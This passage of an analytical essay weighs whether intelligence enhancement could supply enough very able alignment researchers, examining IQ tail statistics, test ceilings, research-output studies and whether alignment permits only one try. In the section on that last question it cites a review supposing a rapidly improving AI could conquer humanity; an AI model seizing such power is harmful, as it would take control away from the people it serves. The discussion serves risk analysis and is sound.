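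A method that works before birth would take a long time to reach 1 per cent of the world's population, which is 80 million people. About 130 million babies are born each year. If 1 per cent of them gained 3 SD, ten years of births would produce 13 million enhanced people, about two million of them with IQs of 160 or more. That is eight times as many as the normal curve predicts for the whole world today, but far short of a fiftyfold increase.

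### Giving the gain to many people or to a few

A project could instead enhance a small number of people who are already near the top. Suppose 1,000 adults at +4 SD each gained 2 SD. There would then be about 1,000 people at +6 or above, compared with the eight or so expected today. If the same gain went to people at random, it would take about 32 million recipients to add that many.

A narrow programme could afford an expensive treatment, monitor each volunteer closely, and choose people who already wanted to work on alignment. It would work best with adults, because testers can measure their ability beforehand, but the methods for enhancing adults are the least developed.

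A programme that uses methods acting before birth can choose only the parents, and exceptional parents usually have less exceptional children. If children inherit 60 per cent of their parents' distance from the average, two parents at +4 SD would have children who average +2.4 SD. A gain of 2 SD would raise that average to +4.4 SD, and only about 40 children in 1,000 would reach +6 SD.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. He accepts that the inventors of a method might not have to share it immediately, but thinks that keeping it from others would provoke a conflict in which the objectors had a legitimate complaint. He considers the case for open access especially strong for genetic methods, because parents already use the same technology to reduce their children's risk of disease.

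His objection is stronger against a lasting monopoly than against a small trial. Any adult treatment would have to begin with a few volunteers, and a trial that recruited scientists would not stop other people from using the treatment later. But an inventor who tried to reserve a proven method for alignment researchers would probably fail, since patients, parents and governments would want it too.

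Broad use also removes the need to guess who will do good research. But it gives no control over what the recipients do, and some would go to work for AI companies.

### Whether the bell curve holds beyond +4 SD

All these figures assume that scores follow the normal curve even at the extremes. The psychologist Russell Warne says in *What does an IQ of 160 mean* that real scores have slightly heavier tails, so very high scorers are more common than the curve predicts. He notes that researchers who search for talented children often describe an IQ of 160 as the top one in 10,000, rather than the one in 31,600 that the normal curve gives. Warne is chief scientist at RIOT IQ, which sells an online intelligence test.

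His own earlier research gives this idea little support. *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected* (Warne, Godwin and Smith, 2013) covers ten large representative datasets, most of which contained about as many gifted people as a normal distribution predicts, or fewer. Keating (1975) did find more very high scorers than expected among the children with IQs above 140 whom the psychologist Lewis Terman studied in the 1920s. But Terman had sought out gifted children, so his sample is poor evidence of how common they are. Representative datasets are better evidence, although even a sample of 100,000 people would contain only about three at +4 or above.

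If very high IQs are more common than the normal curve predicts, the multiples would change more than the number of people added. For example, if one person in 10,000 had an IQ of 160 or higher and the curve was accurate near the average, giving 1 per cent of people a 3 SD gain would make such IQs about 17 times as common, instead of 51 times. It would still add about 12.7 million people, because the newcomers would start at +1 SD or higher, where test makers have plenty of data. The number of people added is therefore the safer figure to use for large gains.

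The worldwide totals also assume an average IQ of 100, but that average applies to a particular country, often a rich one with good schools and healthcare. If the world average on the same test were 95, about 59,000 people would have IQs of 160 or more, instead of 253,000. Because the tail is so thin, the total is as sensitive to a small error in the average as it is to a small gain.

### What an IQ above 160 means

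The top score range on the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), which Warne calls the most widely used adult test, is 130 to 160, according to its manual (quoted in Taub and Benson, 2013). Someone four standard deviations above the mean therefore gets the same score as someone six above.

The publisher could not simply add harder questions, because the samples that set the scale are too small. Canivez (2010) reports in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition* that the test's standardisation sample contained 2,200 people. Warne calculates that such a sample should contain about 0.07 people with an IQ of 160. The 2024 edition has new norms, collected in 2023 and 2024 (Pearson, *WAIS-5 overview brochure*), but any sample of a few thousand people would have the same problem.

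Psychologists can separate able children by giving them tests meant for older people, such as a university entrance exam at age 12. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, lists among the usual reasons for doing this that the harder test has a higher ceiling and distinguishes better between high scorers. This method cannot help rank adults beyond the top of the adult scale, because there is no older group with a harder test.

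High scores are also less precise. Warne puts the typical error of a WAIS-IV score at 2.1 to 2.6 points, but errors are commonly two to four times larger for very high scores, according to a textbook quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Your IQ isn't 160. No one's is*. The error at 160 could therefore be about 4 to 10 points.

Measurement error matters most to a narrow programme that selects volunteers by test score. Suppose the error is 8 points and the test has no ceiling at 160. Adults who score 160 would then have a true level of about 147 on average, because there are far more people at 145 who could score too high by luck than people at 175 who could score too low. If 1,000 of these adults gained 2 SD, their average would be +5.1 SD, and only about 30 would reach +6 SD. The programme could reduce the problem by testing volunteers several times and looking at their past work.

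The Intrinsic Perspective concludes that IQs of 150 or more "simply aren't real". Its evidence is good reason to distrust individual scores, but people could still differ greatly in ability where tests cannot rank them. The more serious problem for the proposal is that nobody could confirm that an enhanced person had reached +6 or +7. The organisers would have to judge from the person's work, and good alignment work is hard to tell from bad.

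### Whether able people would gain as much

The formula also assumes that everyone gains the same amount, whatever their starting level, which is not true of lead removal or stimulants. Estimates for small gains depend heavily on this assumption, because a small gain can lift someone to an IQ of 160 only if they are already close to it. If people near the top gained only 0.25 SD instead of 0.5, treating 10 per cent of the population would raise the number of people with IQs of 160 by about 18 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

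A gain of 3 SD depends much less on whether the treatment works for people who already score high, since most of those it lifts past 160 start between +1 and +2. Even if it did nothing for anyone above +2, giving it to 1 per cent of the population would make IQs of 160 or above about 44 times as common, though it would raise nobody to +6. A narrow programme has no such margin for error, because all its recipients start where evidence about the treatment is likely to be weakest.

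People who use a method may also differ from the general population before treatment. If very able people were twice as likely as others to use it, it would add about twice as many people at the top as it would with equal uptake. The increase would be smaller if very able people used it less because they saw less need for it.

### How many would work on alignment

The normal curve predicts that about 253,000 people already have IQs of 160 or more, and very few of them work on alignment. Yet people who estimate the benefits of enhancement often count everyone above a cutoff as if they would all work on it. Warne cites a study of people identified when young as having IQs of about 160. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates but only 7.5 per cent had academic tenure in any subject.

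In 2025, organisations working on AI safety had about 600 full-time staff in technical research and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical total had grown by about 21 per cent a year. These figures are rough sums of estimated staff numbers at known organisations. They miss academics and company researchers who do relevant work under another name, and include some people who work on other subjects. Technical AI safety also includes work other than alignment, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from attack.

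Nobody knows how many of the 600 have IQs of 160 or more. If half did, which is surely too high, they would be about one in 840 of all people at that level. The next table therefore uses one in 1,000 as a high estimate of the share who enter the field. It shows how many people each programme would add and how many of them would work on alignment.

| Programme | Added at IQ 160 or above | Of these, in alignment | Added at +6 or above | Of these, in alignment |
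|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD for 10% | 160,000 | 160 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 SD for 1% | 105,000 | 105 | 23 | 0 |
| 2 SD for 1% | 1.8 million | 1,800 | 2,500 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 SD for 1% | 12.7 million | 12,700 | 108,000 | 108 |

If only one in 10,000 entered the field, every alignment figure would be a tenth as large. The share could also rise, because people who grew up with advanced AI might care more about the problem. Whether it rose would depend partly on why so few very able people work on alignment now.

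Based on the table, broad use looks much less promising for a plan that needs people at +6 or +7. Giving 2 SD to 80 million people would add two or three alignment researchers at +6. Benson-Tilsen wants many people at +7. Giving 3 SD to the same 80 million would produce about 2,500 people at that level, and two or three of them would work on alignment. If IQs of 160 were enough, a 3 SD gain would add about 20 times as many researchers as the whole technical field had in 2025.

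A narrow programme could avoid these losses by accepting only people who had committed to alignment. But if one in 1,000 people with IQs of 160 now works in the field, there are only about 250 possible volunteers. A programme that wanted 1,000 participants would have to persuade most of them to change careers, which it could try without enhancing anyone.

New researchers also need somewhere to work. AI safety training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical staff counted a year earlier. Organisations already lack experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Exceptionally able people might need less supervision, but thousands of them would still need salaries, computers and colleagues who could recognise good work.

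## What extra ability does for research output

Thousands of new researchers would matter more if each also got more done. That depends on how steeply research output rises with ability among people who are already very able. The best evidence, from studies that followed gifted adolescents and young mathematicians for decades, suggests that each extra SD of ability multiplies output by about 1.5, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.5. Hardly anyone in these studies can have been near +6 SD, so they don't show how output changes with ability at that level.

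### What increasing returns would mean

Benson-Tilsen believes that the returns to intelligence increase. He claims that a person adds much more to the world by going from an IQ of 130 to 160 than by going from 100 to 130, though he marks this claim as needing a citation. This belief supports his preference for strong enhancement methods, because if small gains are worth disproportionately little, a weak method has to be far easier to develop to justify the effort.

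His claim is true if each SD of IQ multiplies output by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 1.5, and a person with an IQ of 100 produces one unit of research. At 130 the same person would produce 2.25 units, a rise of 1.25. At 160 they would produce 5.06, a further rise of 2.81. The second 30 points add more than twice as much output as the first 30, although each multiplies it by 2.25.

A stronger version of the claim would have the multiple itself grow, so that going from +4 to +5 multiplies output by more than going from +1 to +2. The opposite view is that extra ability stops helping at some point. To compare these views, we need the multiple per SD at different levels. If one group produces R times as much as another and is d SDs more able on average, then:

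multiple per SD = R^(1/d)

For example, a group that is 2 SD more able and produces four times as much has a multiple of 2 per SD.

### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability helps creative work only up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120. Beyond that, personality, effort and luck decide who does well. If this were right, moving a researcher from +4 to +6 would achieve nothing. The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the idea that some problems need a minimum level of ability, but that idea would make very high ability more valuable.

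Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and found little consistent support for a threshold above which extra ability stops mattering for creativity. The studies that reported one disagreed on where it lay, and several had small samples. Larger studies found none. Even J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who popularised the idea, could not confirm it. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that people who reasoned below average as children rarely achieve much creatively, but high ability does not guarantee creative achievement.

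Poor study design can make it look as if there is a threshold. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) point out in *Intellectual Precocity* that a test which is too easy gives everyone in the top 1 per cent almost the same score, so the scores cannot predict which of them will do better. Researchers can also miss a real difference if they study too few people, stop following them too early, or look at achievements that are common in the group, such as a university degree.

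The overall link between ability and creative achievement is still weak. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.16 in the general population and 0.19 for achievement in science. Most of the studies used a questionnaire in which people reported their own achievements, and the meta-analysis excluded gifted samples.

Even a weak correlation between ability and output can mean that extra ability multiplies output substantially, because output varies so much between people. If *r* is the correlation between ability and the logarithm of output, and *s* is the SD of that logarithm, each SD of ability multiplies expected output by e^(*rs*). Suppose *s* is between 1 and 1.5, so that a person 1 SD above the average in output produces about three to four and a half times as much as a typical person. A correlation of 0.19 would then give a multiple of 1.2 to 1.3, even though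 ability would explain less than 4 per cent of the variation between people.

Some evidence from earnings seems to favour a plateau. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the incomes of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

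This result is about how able the highest earners are, not how much the most able people earn. If ability raised everyone's salary but a few people also won a large lottery, the richest people would be lottery winners of ordinary ability, even though an extra SD was worth as much at the top as anywhere else. Inherited advantages and lucky early promotions could have a similar effect on real incomes. The study is a good reason not to infer great intelligence from great success, but it does not show that extra ability stops being useful. It also concerns pay, which can have little to do with research.

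### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The longest-running test of the threshold hypothesis comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project that has followed gifted adolescents since the early 1970s. Its participants took the SAT, a university entrance exam, by age 13, when it was hard enough to show differences even among very able children.

Lubinski and Benbow, who run the study, divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1 per cent into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or literature, secured a patent or reached a high income. If scores followed the normal curve, these two quarters were only about 0.7 SD apart on average. The bottom quarter also did far better than the general population, in which about 1 per cent of people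 hold a patent.

Researchers can also use the project to compare people in the top 1 per cent with people in the top 1 in 10,000. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 people about four decades after they tested in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning. Lubinski and Benbow report separately on a group of 563 from the top 1 per cent, and on two groups from the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, one of 320 SMPY participants and one of 259 people from a talent search at Duke University.

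| Outcome | Top 1% | Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) | Top 1 in 10,000 (SMPY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure at a research university | 4.1% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one patent | 11.5% | 9% | 15% |
| At least one refereed publication | 22.6% | 39% | 24% |

The tenure figure for the top 1 per cent comes from the group of 1,650, and the other two figures in that column come from the group of 563. Assuming a normal distribution, average ability is about +2.7 SD in the top 1 per cent and about +4.0 SD in the top 1 in 10,000, a gap of 1.3 SD. The six comparisons in the table give multiples of 0.8 to 1.6 per SD, averaging about 1.2. Higher ability usually goes with more achievement here, but the advantage is modest, and the Duke group holds fewer patents than the less selective group.

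These figures probably understate the effect. The more selective groups had about ten fewer years to earn tenure or file a patent. The patent figures also record only whether someone holds a patent, so a person with one counts the same as the member of the Duke group who holds 43. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell report that the 1,650 people in the top 1 per cent had produced 7,572 refereed articles, an average of 4.6 each. Most of those articles must have come from a minority, since more than three quarters of the comparable group of 563 had published nothing.

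Comparing the most selective groups with the whole population gives higher multiples. Their patent rates were 9 and 15 per cent, against 1 per cent for the population. The gap in ability is about 4 SD, so the rate rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 per SD. These multiples also reflect every other advantage the groups had.

The type of ability matters as well as the amount. The 563 people in the group took tests of spatial reasoning as well as the SAT, and 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of work they had produced, and their spatial scores explained another 7.5 per cent. People who published in science, technology or mathematics tended to be strong in all three. Two people with the same IQ could therefore be suited to quite different research, and knowing only that someone's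 IQ had risen would not tell us which kind suited them.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because teenagers from around the world sit the same exam before anyone knows who will succeed. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each participant attempts six problems worth up to 42 points in total. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematical publications and citations up to 2015.

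Agarwal and Gaule compared participants from the same country and year and found that each extra point was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. A difference of one standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 1.3 times as many publications and 1.6 times as many citations.

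Those multiples are a little too low because of how the calculation treats zeros. Only 22 per cent of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and many never published in the subject. Zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to everyone's count before taking logarithms. With that one subtracted again, the average in their online appendix corresponds to a participant with 0.54 publications. Someone who scored 1 SD higher would have about 1.07, or twice as many. The same correction raises the multiple for citations to about 2.2.

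Part of this effect comes from career choice. A participant who scored 1 SD above the average had about a 33 per cent chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, or 1.5 times the average chance. Dividing the corrected multiples by 1.5 gives a very rough estimate that someone who would become a mathematician anyway produces 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. This smaller multiple suits a programme that enhances people already committed to alignment. A programme open to everyone might also benefit if abler people were more likely to choose research, but earlier figures suggest very few of them choose alignment.

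The chance of a rare honour rises faster with ability than ordinary output does. About 0.9 per cent of participants were invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. For those who scored 1 SD higher, the expected share is about 2.3 per cent, or 2.5 times as high. Points on the hardest problems also predicted later publications and citations about 1.8 times as strongly as points on the easier ones. Both results fit Benson-Tilsen's view that the top of the range matters most.

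Among people with a mathematics doctorate in the study, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. This is weak evidence about output, because a prize goes to whoever comes first, even if the runner-up is almost as good. Only a handful of the participants had won a Fields Medal, and nobody knows how many SDs separate gold medallists from other graduates. The chance of winning would rise 3.7-fold per SD if the gap were 3 SD, and 7-fold if it were 2 SD.

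There is also no reliable way to convert Olympiad points into IQ. The participants had qualified through national competitions, so they probably varied less in general ability than the population does. If so, 1 SD of their scores would represent less than 1 SD of IQ, and the multiple per SD of IQ would be higher. But the scores also reflect training and a liking for mathematics, which would keep helping a mathematician even without higher general intelligence.

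### Separating ability from motivation, schooling and opportunity

The SMPY group from the top 1 in 10,000 is 15 times as likely as the general population to hold a patent, but ability may not explain the whole difference. These children had also entered a talent search, often with the help of parents or teachers, and some received special schooling afterwards. If ability explained the whole difference, each of the group's 4 SD of extra intelligence would multiply the chance of holding a patent by 2.0. If it explained half, measured on a logarithmic scale, the multiple would be 1.4 per SD.

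People who make this mistake usually compare the group with everyone else rather than with people who had the same opportunities. Comparing adolescents within the top 1 per cent removes some of the problem, since all of them had scored well enough to receive attention, but they still differ in motivation and family background.

It is easier to check whether schooling explains the link between ability and research output. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) grouped 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent in ability by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Among people with the same degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report that the result also held after accounting for the quality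 of the university.

Whether to remove the effect of schooling depends on the method of enhancement. A child born with higher ability may get into a better university because of it, so that advantage is part of the enhancement's effect. A 40-year-old who receives a treatment has already finished university and would get only the direct effect.

Motivation is harder to rule out. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) rejects the idea that ability stops mattering at the top, but it also reports that interests and lifestyle preferences affect the careers and persistence of gifted adolescents and leading graduate students. A person who enjoys mathematics at 13 will probably practise it more, score higher and publish more. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of that enjoyment from the effect of ability, because nobody assigned ability at random.

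Agarwal and Gaule tested one other explanation, that winning a medal itself helps a person's career. They compared people who scored just high enough for a medal with people who just missed one. The medal made no detectable difference to later publications. The estimate is imprecise, but an effect larger than about 16 per cent is unlikely, so medals can explain only part of the difference between high and low scorers. The test does not rule out an advantage from years of coaching.

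Their study also found that participants from low-income countries published about a third less mathematics than participants from rich countries with the same Olympiad score. In the regression, this gap was as large as the effect of scoring 12 points lower, or 1.1 SD. It might reflect poor universities and a lack of money, but also a preference for better-paid careers, or harder Olympiad training that made some people's scores a less accurate guide to their ability. If circumstances are the main cause, giving able people a good place to work could achieve about as much as a gain of 1 SD.

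Studies of inventors support the same conclusion. Agarwal and Gaule cite Aghion and colleagues, who found only a fairly weak link in Finland between men's visuospatial scores on an army entrance test and whether they became inventors. They also cite Bell and colleagues, who found that American children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Ability and family income are correlated, so neither result separates their effects, but a tenfold difference is much larger than the probable effect of 1 or 2 SD of ability.

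### How far a few people carry a field

Individual output is very unequal. One Olympiad participant received 11,062 citations, about 7 per cent of the total for all 4,710 participants. Without its leading person, a field might lose less than 7 per cent of its progress, because colleagues and rivals could have made some of the same discoveries a little later.

Researchers can test this using sudden deaths, which remove leading scientists for reasons unrelated to the state of their field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was largest for collaborators who worked on similar ideas to the star, whether or not they worked in the same place. Stars therefore add to their collaborators' output, but most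 of that output continues without them.

Newcomers to a field can even gain when a star scientist dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that the star's former collaborators then published less in the star's specialty, while people who had never worked with the star published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to enter the field while the star was alive and dominated it with close colleagues.

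In 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost none, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare what happened to those who remained. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no evidence that physicists, chemists and mathematicians became less productive after losing eminent colleagues in their own department. But in *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in mathematics whose departments lost strong professors were less likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal or to become full professors.

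These studies select people by achievement rather than IQ, and they mainly measure what happens to others after a star is gone, so they cannot give a multiple per SD. But they suggest that a brilliant researcher's publication list overstates what the field would lose without them. Suppose a gain of 2 SD makes a researcher 2.25 times as productive, but other people would soon have done 40 per cent of the extra work. The net gain to the field would then be equivalent to a multiple of 1.75.

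New talent can also displace people already in the field. Agarwal and Gaule cite a study by Borjas and Doran (2012) of the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. They competed with American mathematicians for a limited number of posts, and some Americans lost out. Enhanced alignment researchers would have the same effect if funders did not create enough new jobs.

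Star scientists might matter more in a very small field. When thousands of people work on related problems, somebody can usually take over from a scientist who dies. If only a few people understand a problem, there may be no successor, and a leading researcher's most important work may be to train one.

### A range for the output multiple

The next table collects the estimates. They measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning.

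| Comparison | Measure | Multiple per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% and top 1 in 10,000 | Tenure, patents, publications | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| General population | Self-reported achievement in science | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Olympiad participants who become mathematicians | Publications and citations | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| General population and top 1 in 10,000 | At least one patent | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| All Olympiad participants | Publications and citations | 1.3 to 2.2 |
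| All Olympiad participants | Invitation to speak at the Congress | 2.5 |

A reasonable working range is 1.2 to 2.5, with 1.5 as a central guess. The lower figure would be right if motivation and opportunity explain much of the apparent effect, and the higher one if a field's important results are more like the work that earns rare honours than like ordinary publications. Errors in measuring ability also hide part of its effect. The range is a judgement based on imperfect studies, not a statistical calculation.

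The uncertainty grows quickly with the size of the gain, because the multiple applies again for each SD.

| Gain | 1.2 per SD | 1.5 per SD | 2.5 per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 SD | 1.4 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 SD | 1.7 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

A gain of 3 SD might therefore make a researcher anywhere from less than twice to more than fifteen times as productive. Anyone who gives a single figure for the benefit of enhancement has chosen a point in this range, often without saying so.

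If all of the roughly 600 technical AI safety staff gained 2 SD, and each SD multiplied output by 1.5 as in the table, the gain in their combined output would equal a little over four years of ordinary recruitment at the field's recent growth rate of 21 per cent a year. With a multiplier of 1.2 it would equal about two years of recruitment, and with 2.5 nearly ten. This comparison assumes that new recruits would be as good as the present staff and that greater numbers can make up for lower ability. If alignment has parts that only exceptional people can solve, recruitment would not be a substitute for enhancement at all.

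### How far +6 lies outside the evidence

The proposal calls for people at about +6 or +7, but the most selective groups in these studies average only about +4. They contain 579 people in total, and on a normal curve, one or two would be expected to be at +5 or above. The chance that any of them reaches +6 is about 0.6 per cent. Some of the children came close to the maximum SAT score before they were 13, so the test could not show how far above the others they were.

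The Olympiad brings together some of the world's best young mathematicians, but it does not test general intelligence, and nobody knows the participants' IQs. A few of them may well be at +5 or more. If so, their results have been averaged with those of many less able people, and no study has separated them out.

Any estimate for +6 therefore assumes that the pattern seen below about +4 continues for another 2 SD. If it does, the central guess is that taking a researcher from +4 to +6 would multiply their output by 2.3. If ability stopped helping at +4, their output would not change, and if each extra SD tripled output, it would be 9 times as high. Current data cannot rule out either extreme. The lack of a plateau up to +4 counts somewhat against ability ceasing to help there, and the faster rise in rare honours is some reason to take a stronger effect seriously.

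## Whether alignment is a problem that a few stronger thinkers could solve

Making researchers more productive helps only if more work of the present kind can solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can. They think the field lacks people who can recognise a correct answer, so a bigger field would mostly produce more wrong ones. If they are right, the value of a 2 SD gain depends on whether it makes anyone capable enough to solve the problem.

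### The argument from Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their steps, but the argument on If Anyone Builds It runs roughly as follows:

1. The first attempt to align a superintelligence has to succeed.
2. Today's researchers cannot reliably tell a correct theory from one that merely persuades them. Alchemists had the same trouble when they believed they knew how to turn lead into gold.
3. This is a human weakness, not a law of nature. Einstein worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, from very little evidence, decades before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground.
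4. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalising so reliably that whenever they expected an idea to work, it would work.
5. Many such people, given years or decades, might therefore succeed on the first attempt.

The argument depends most on the claim about people smarter than Einstein, which is also the hardest to check because nobody has met such a person. History and psychology offer some evidence on the other claims.

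### Whether there is only one try

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute defend a version of the first step. The paper is mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, but much of its reasoning applies equally to people. An alignment programme ends with a judgement that the next AI system is safe to use. If that judgement is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

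Researchers also cannot safely run the decisive test, which would be to put a very powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, small models they have deliberately misaligned, and measurements of a model's internal workings. They then have to judge how far the results apply to a more capable AI.

Critics reply that developers will get many tries with weaker systems first. *IABIED* (2025), a critical review of the book on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that the danger depends on how fast AI improves. An AI that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level would almost certainly be able to conquer humanity. If AI took a decade to go from human level to somewhat better than any human at every task, the reviewer thinks it probably could not conquer humanity, partly because people would have used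 earlier AI to build defences. People could then survive some failures and learn from them. The reviewer expects AI to improve fast enough to be worrying, but finds Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident.

Theoretical predictions about nuclear weapons have been both right and wrong. Before the first test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The designers included some of the best physicists of their time, and they had years of test data.

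The claim that researchers get only one try at alignment therefore seems plausible for the last stage and wrong for most of the earlier stages. Enhanced researchers would matter most when people have to reason from what they have tested to what they cannot safely test.

### Whether researchers can recognise a wrong theory

Very able people have often agreed on something false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon it. Physics recovers from such mistakes because its theories are fairly easy to test, while psychology recovers more slowly. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research at a given moment could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and that people might be unable to tell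 which.

Adding researchers does little about a mistake they all share. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe design. If their errors are independent, all five will approve it about once in 3,000 cases. But if a shared false assumption leads them all to approve in one case out of ten, the design will get past them at least 10 per cent of the time. Even fifty reviewers with the same training would not lower that minimum unless someone questioned the assumption.

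The history of alchemy is a weak argument for relying on exceptional thinkers. Isaac Newton, one of the most able people in history, spent decades on alchemy. Chemistry replaced it as experimenters, who did not need to be cleverer than Newton, learned to weigh and purify substances and to publish results that others could repeat.

### Einstein's mistakes, and the theories nobody remembers

Einstein's route to general relativity was less direct than the argument suggests. He began in 1907, and in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version with the wrong equations. Einstein defended it for about two years, although it explained less than half of a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury. The equations he reached in November 1915 explained all of it. So he too believed a persuasive wrong theory for a time, and a measurement astronomers had made decades earlier helped convince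 him he had found the right one. He later spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and did not find it.

The example also comes from a biased sample, because people remember bold theories that turned out to be right. If fifty theorists of Einstein's ability each became certain of a theory on slight evidence, and two were correct, textbooks would describe those two. A reader might conclude that a genius needs hardly any evidence, even though the success rate was 4 per cent. To estimate the real rate, a historian would also have to collect the confident failures, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not attempt. They do admit that this kind of genius is rare even among the best scientists.

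Einstein's example shows that a person can sometimes work out a great deal from little evidence. That is enough to support the "might" in their argument, but it does not show how often someone slightly more able would be right.

### Whether judgement improves with IQ

Someone is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that things they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers would stop being systematically overconfident or underconfident. They want more than calibration, because a researcher who always said "perhaps 60 per cent" could be perfectly calibrated and still have no AI design that anyone should switch on.

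Within the ordinary range of IQ, people with higher scores tend to make better forecasts. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson studied 3,946 people over 50 in England who had estimated their chances of living to various ages. He compared their estimates with official life tables, allowing for differences in health and lifestyle. According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), people in the lowest 2.5 per cent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as people in the top 2.5 per cent. Dawson found the same pattern when he used genetic variants linked to IQ instead of test scores, which is some evidence that higher intelligence causes better forecasts.

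The effect is real but gradual. On a normal curve, the averages of these two groups are about 4.7 SD apart. If errors shrink by the same proportion with each SD, halving them over that distance means a reduction of about 14 per cent per SD. A gain of 2 SD would cut errors by about a quarter.

Making a quarter fewer errors doesn't help much with a problem that allows only one try. Suppose a design for a safe superintelligence depends on ten separate judgements, and a researcher gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. All ten will be right about 60 per cent of the time. If the researcher makes a quarter fewer errors, that rises to 68 per cent. Guessing one's lifespan is very different from judging a theory of machine minds, though, and the relationship might be steeper among people far above average. Dawson's data don't show whether it is.

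Higher ability may also change the direction of people's errors. Dawson (2023), in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, compared what 36,312 people in the UK expected to happen to their finances with what happened to their household income a year later. The most able were 22 per cent more likely to be realistic than the least able, 35 per cent less likely to be too optimistic, and 53 per cent more likely to be too pessimistic. A shift towards pessimism might be useful in alignment even when it isn't more accurate, because wrongly accepting a dangerous design could be catastrophic, whereas wrongly rejecting a safe one would waste time.

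The evidence is worse for the failing Yudkowsky and Soares describe, attachment to one's own ideas. Psychologists call it myside bias when people seek and weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research that measured this bias in several ways and found very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people listed arguments for and against their own position. They tended to list more in favour, and more intelligent people were just as one-sided as everyone else.

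Myside bias seems to be unusual in being unrelated to intelligence. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports that almost every other cognitive bias in the early studies by the same research group was related to intelligence. But whether those other biases are related to intelligence depends on how psychologists test for them. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists several classic errors, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), that are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Seeing two versions side by side can alert a clever person to the trick. An alignment researcher facing a new problem usually sees only one version, with nothing to warn of a possible error.

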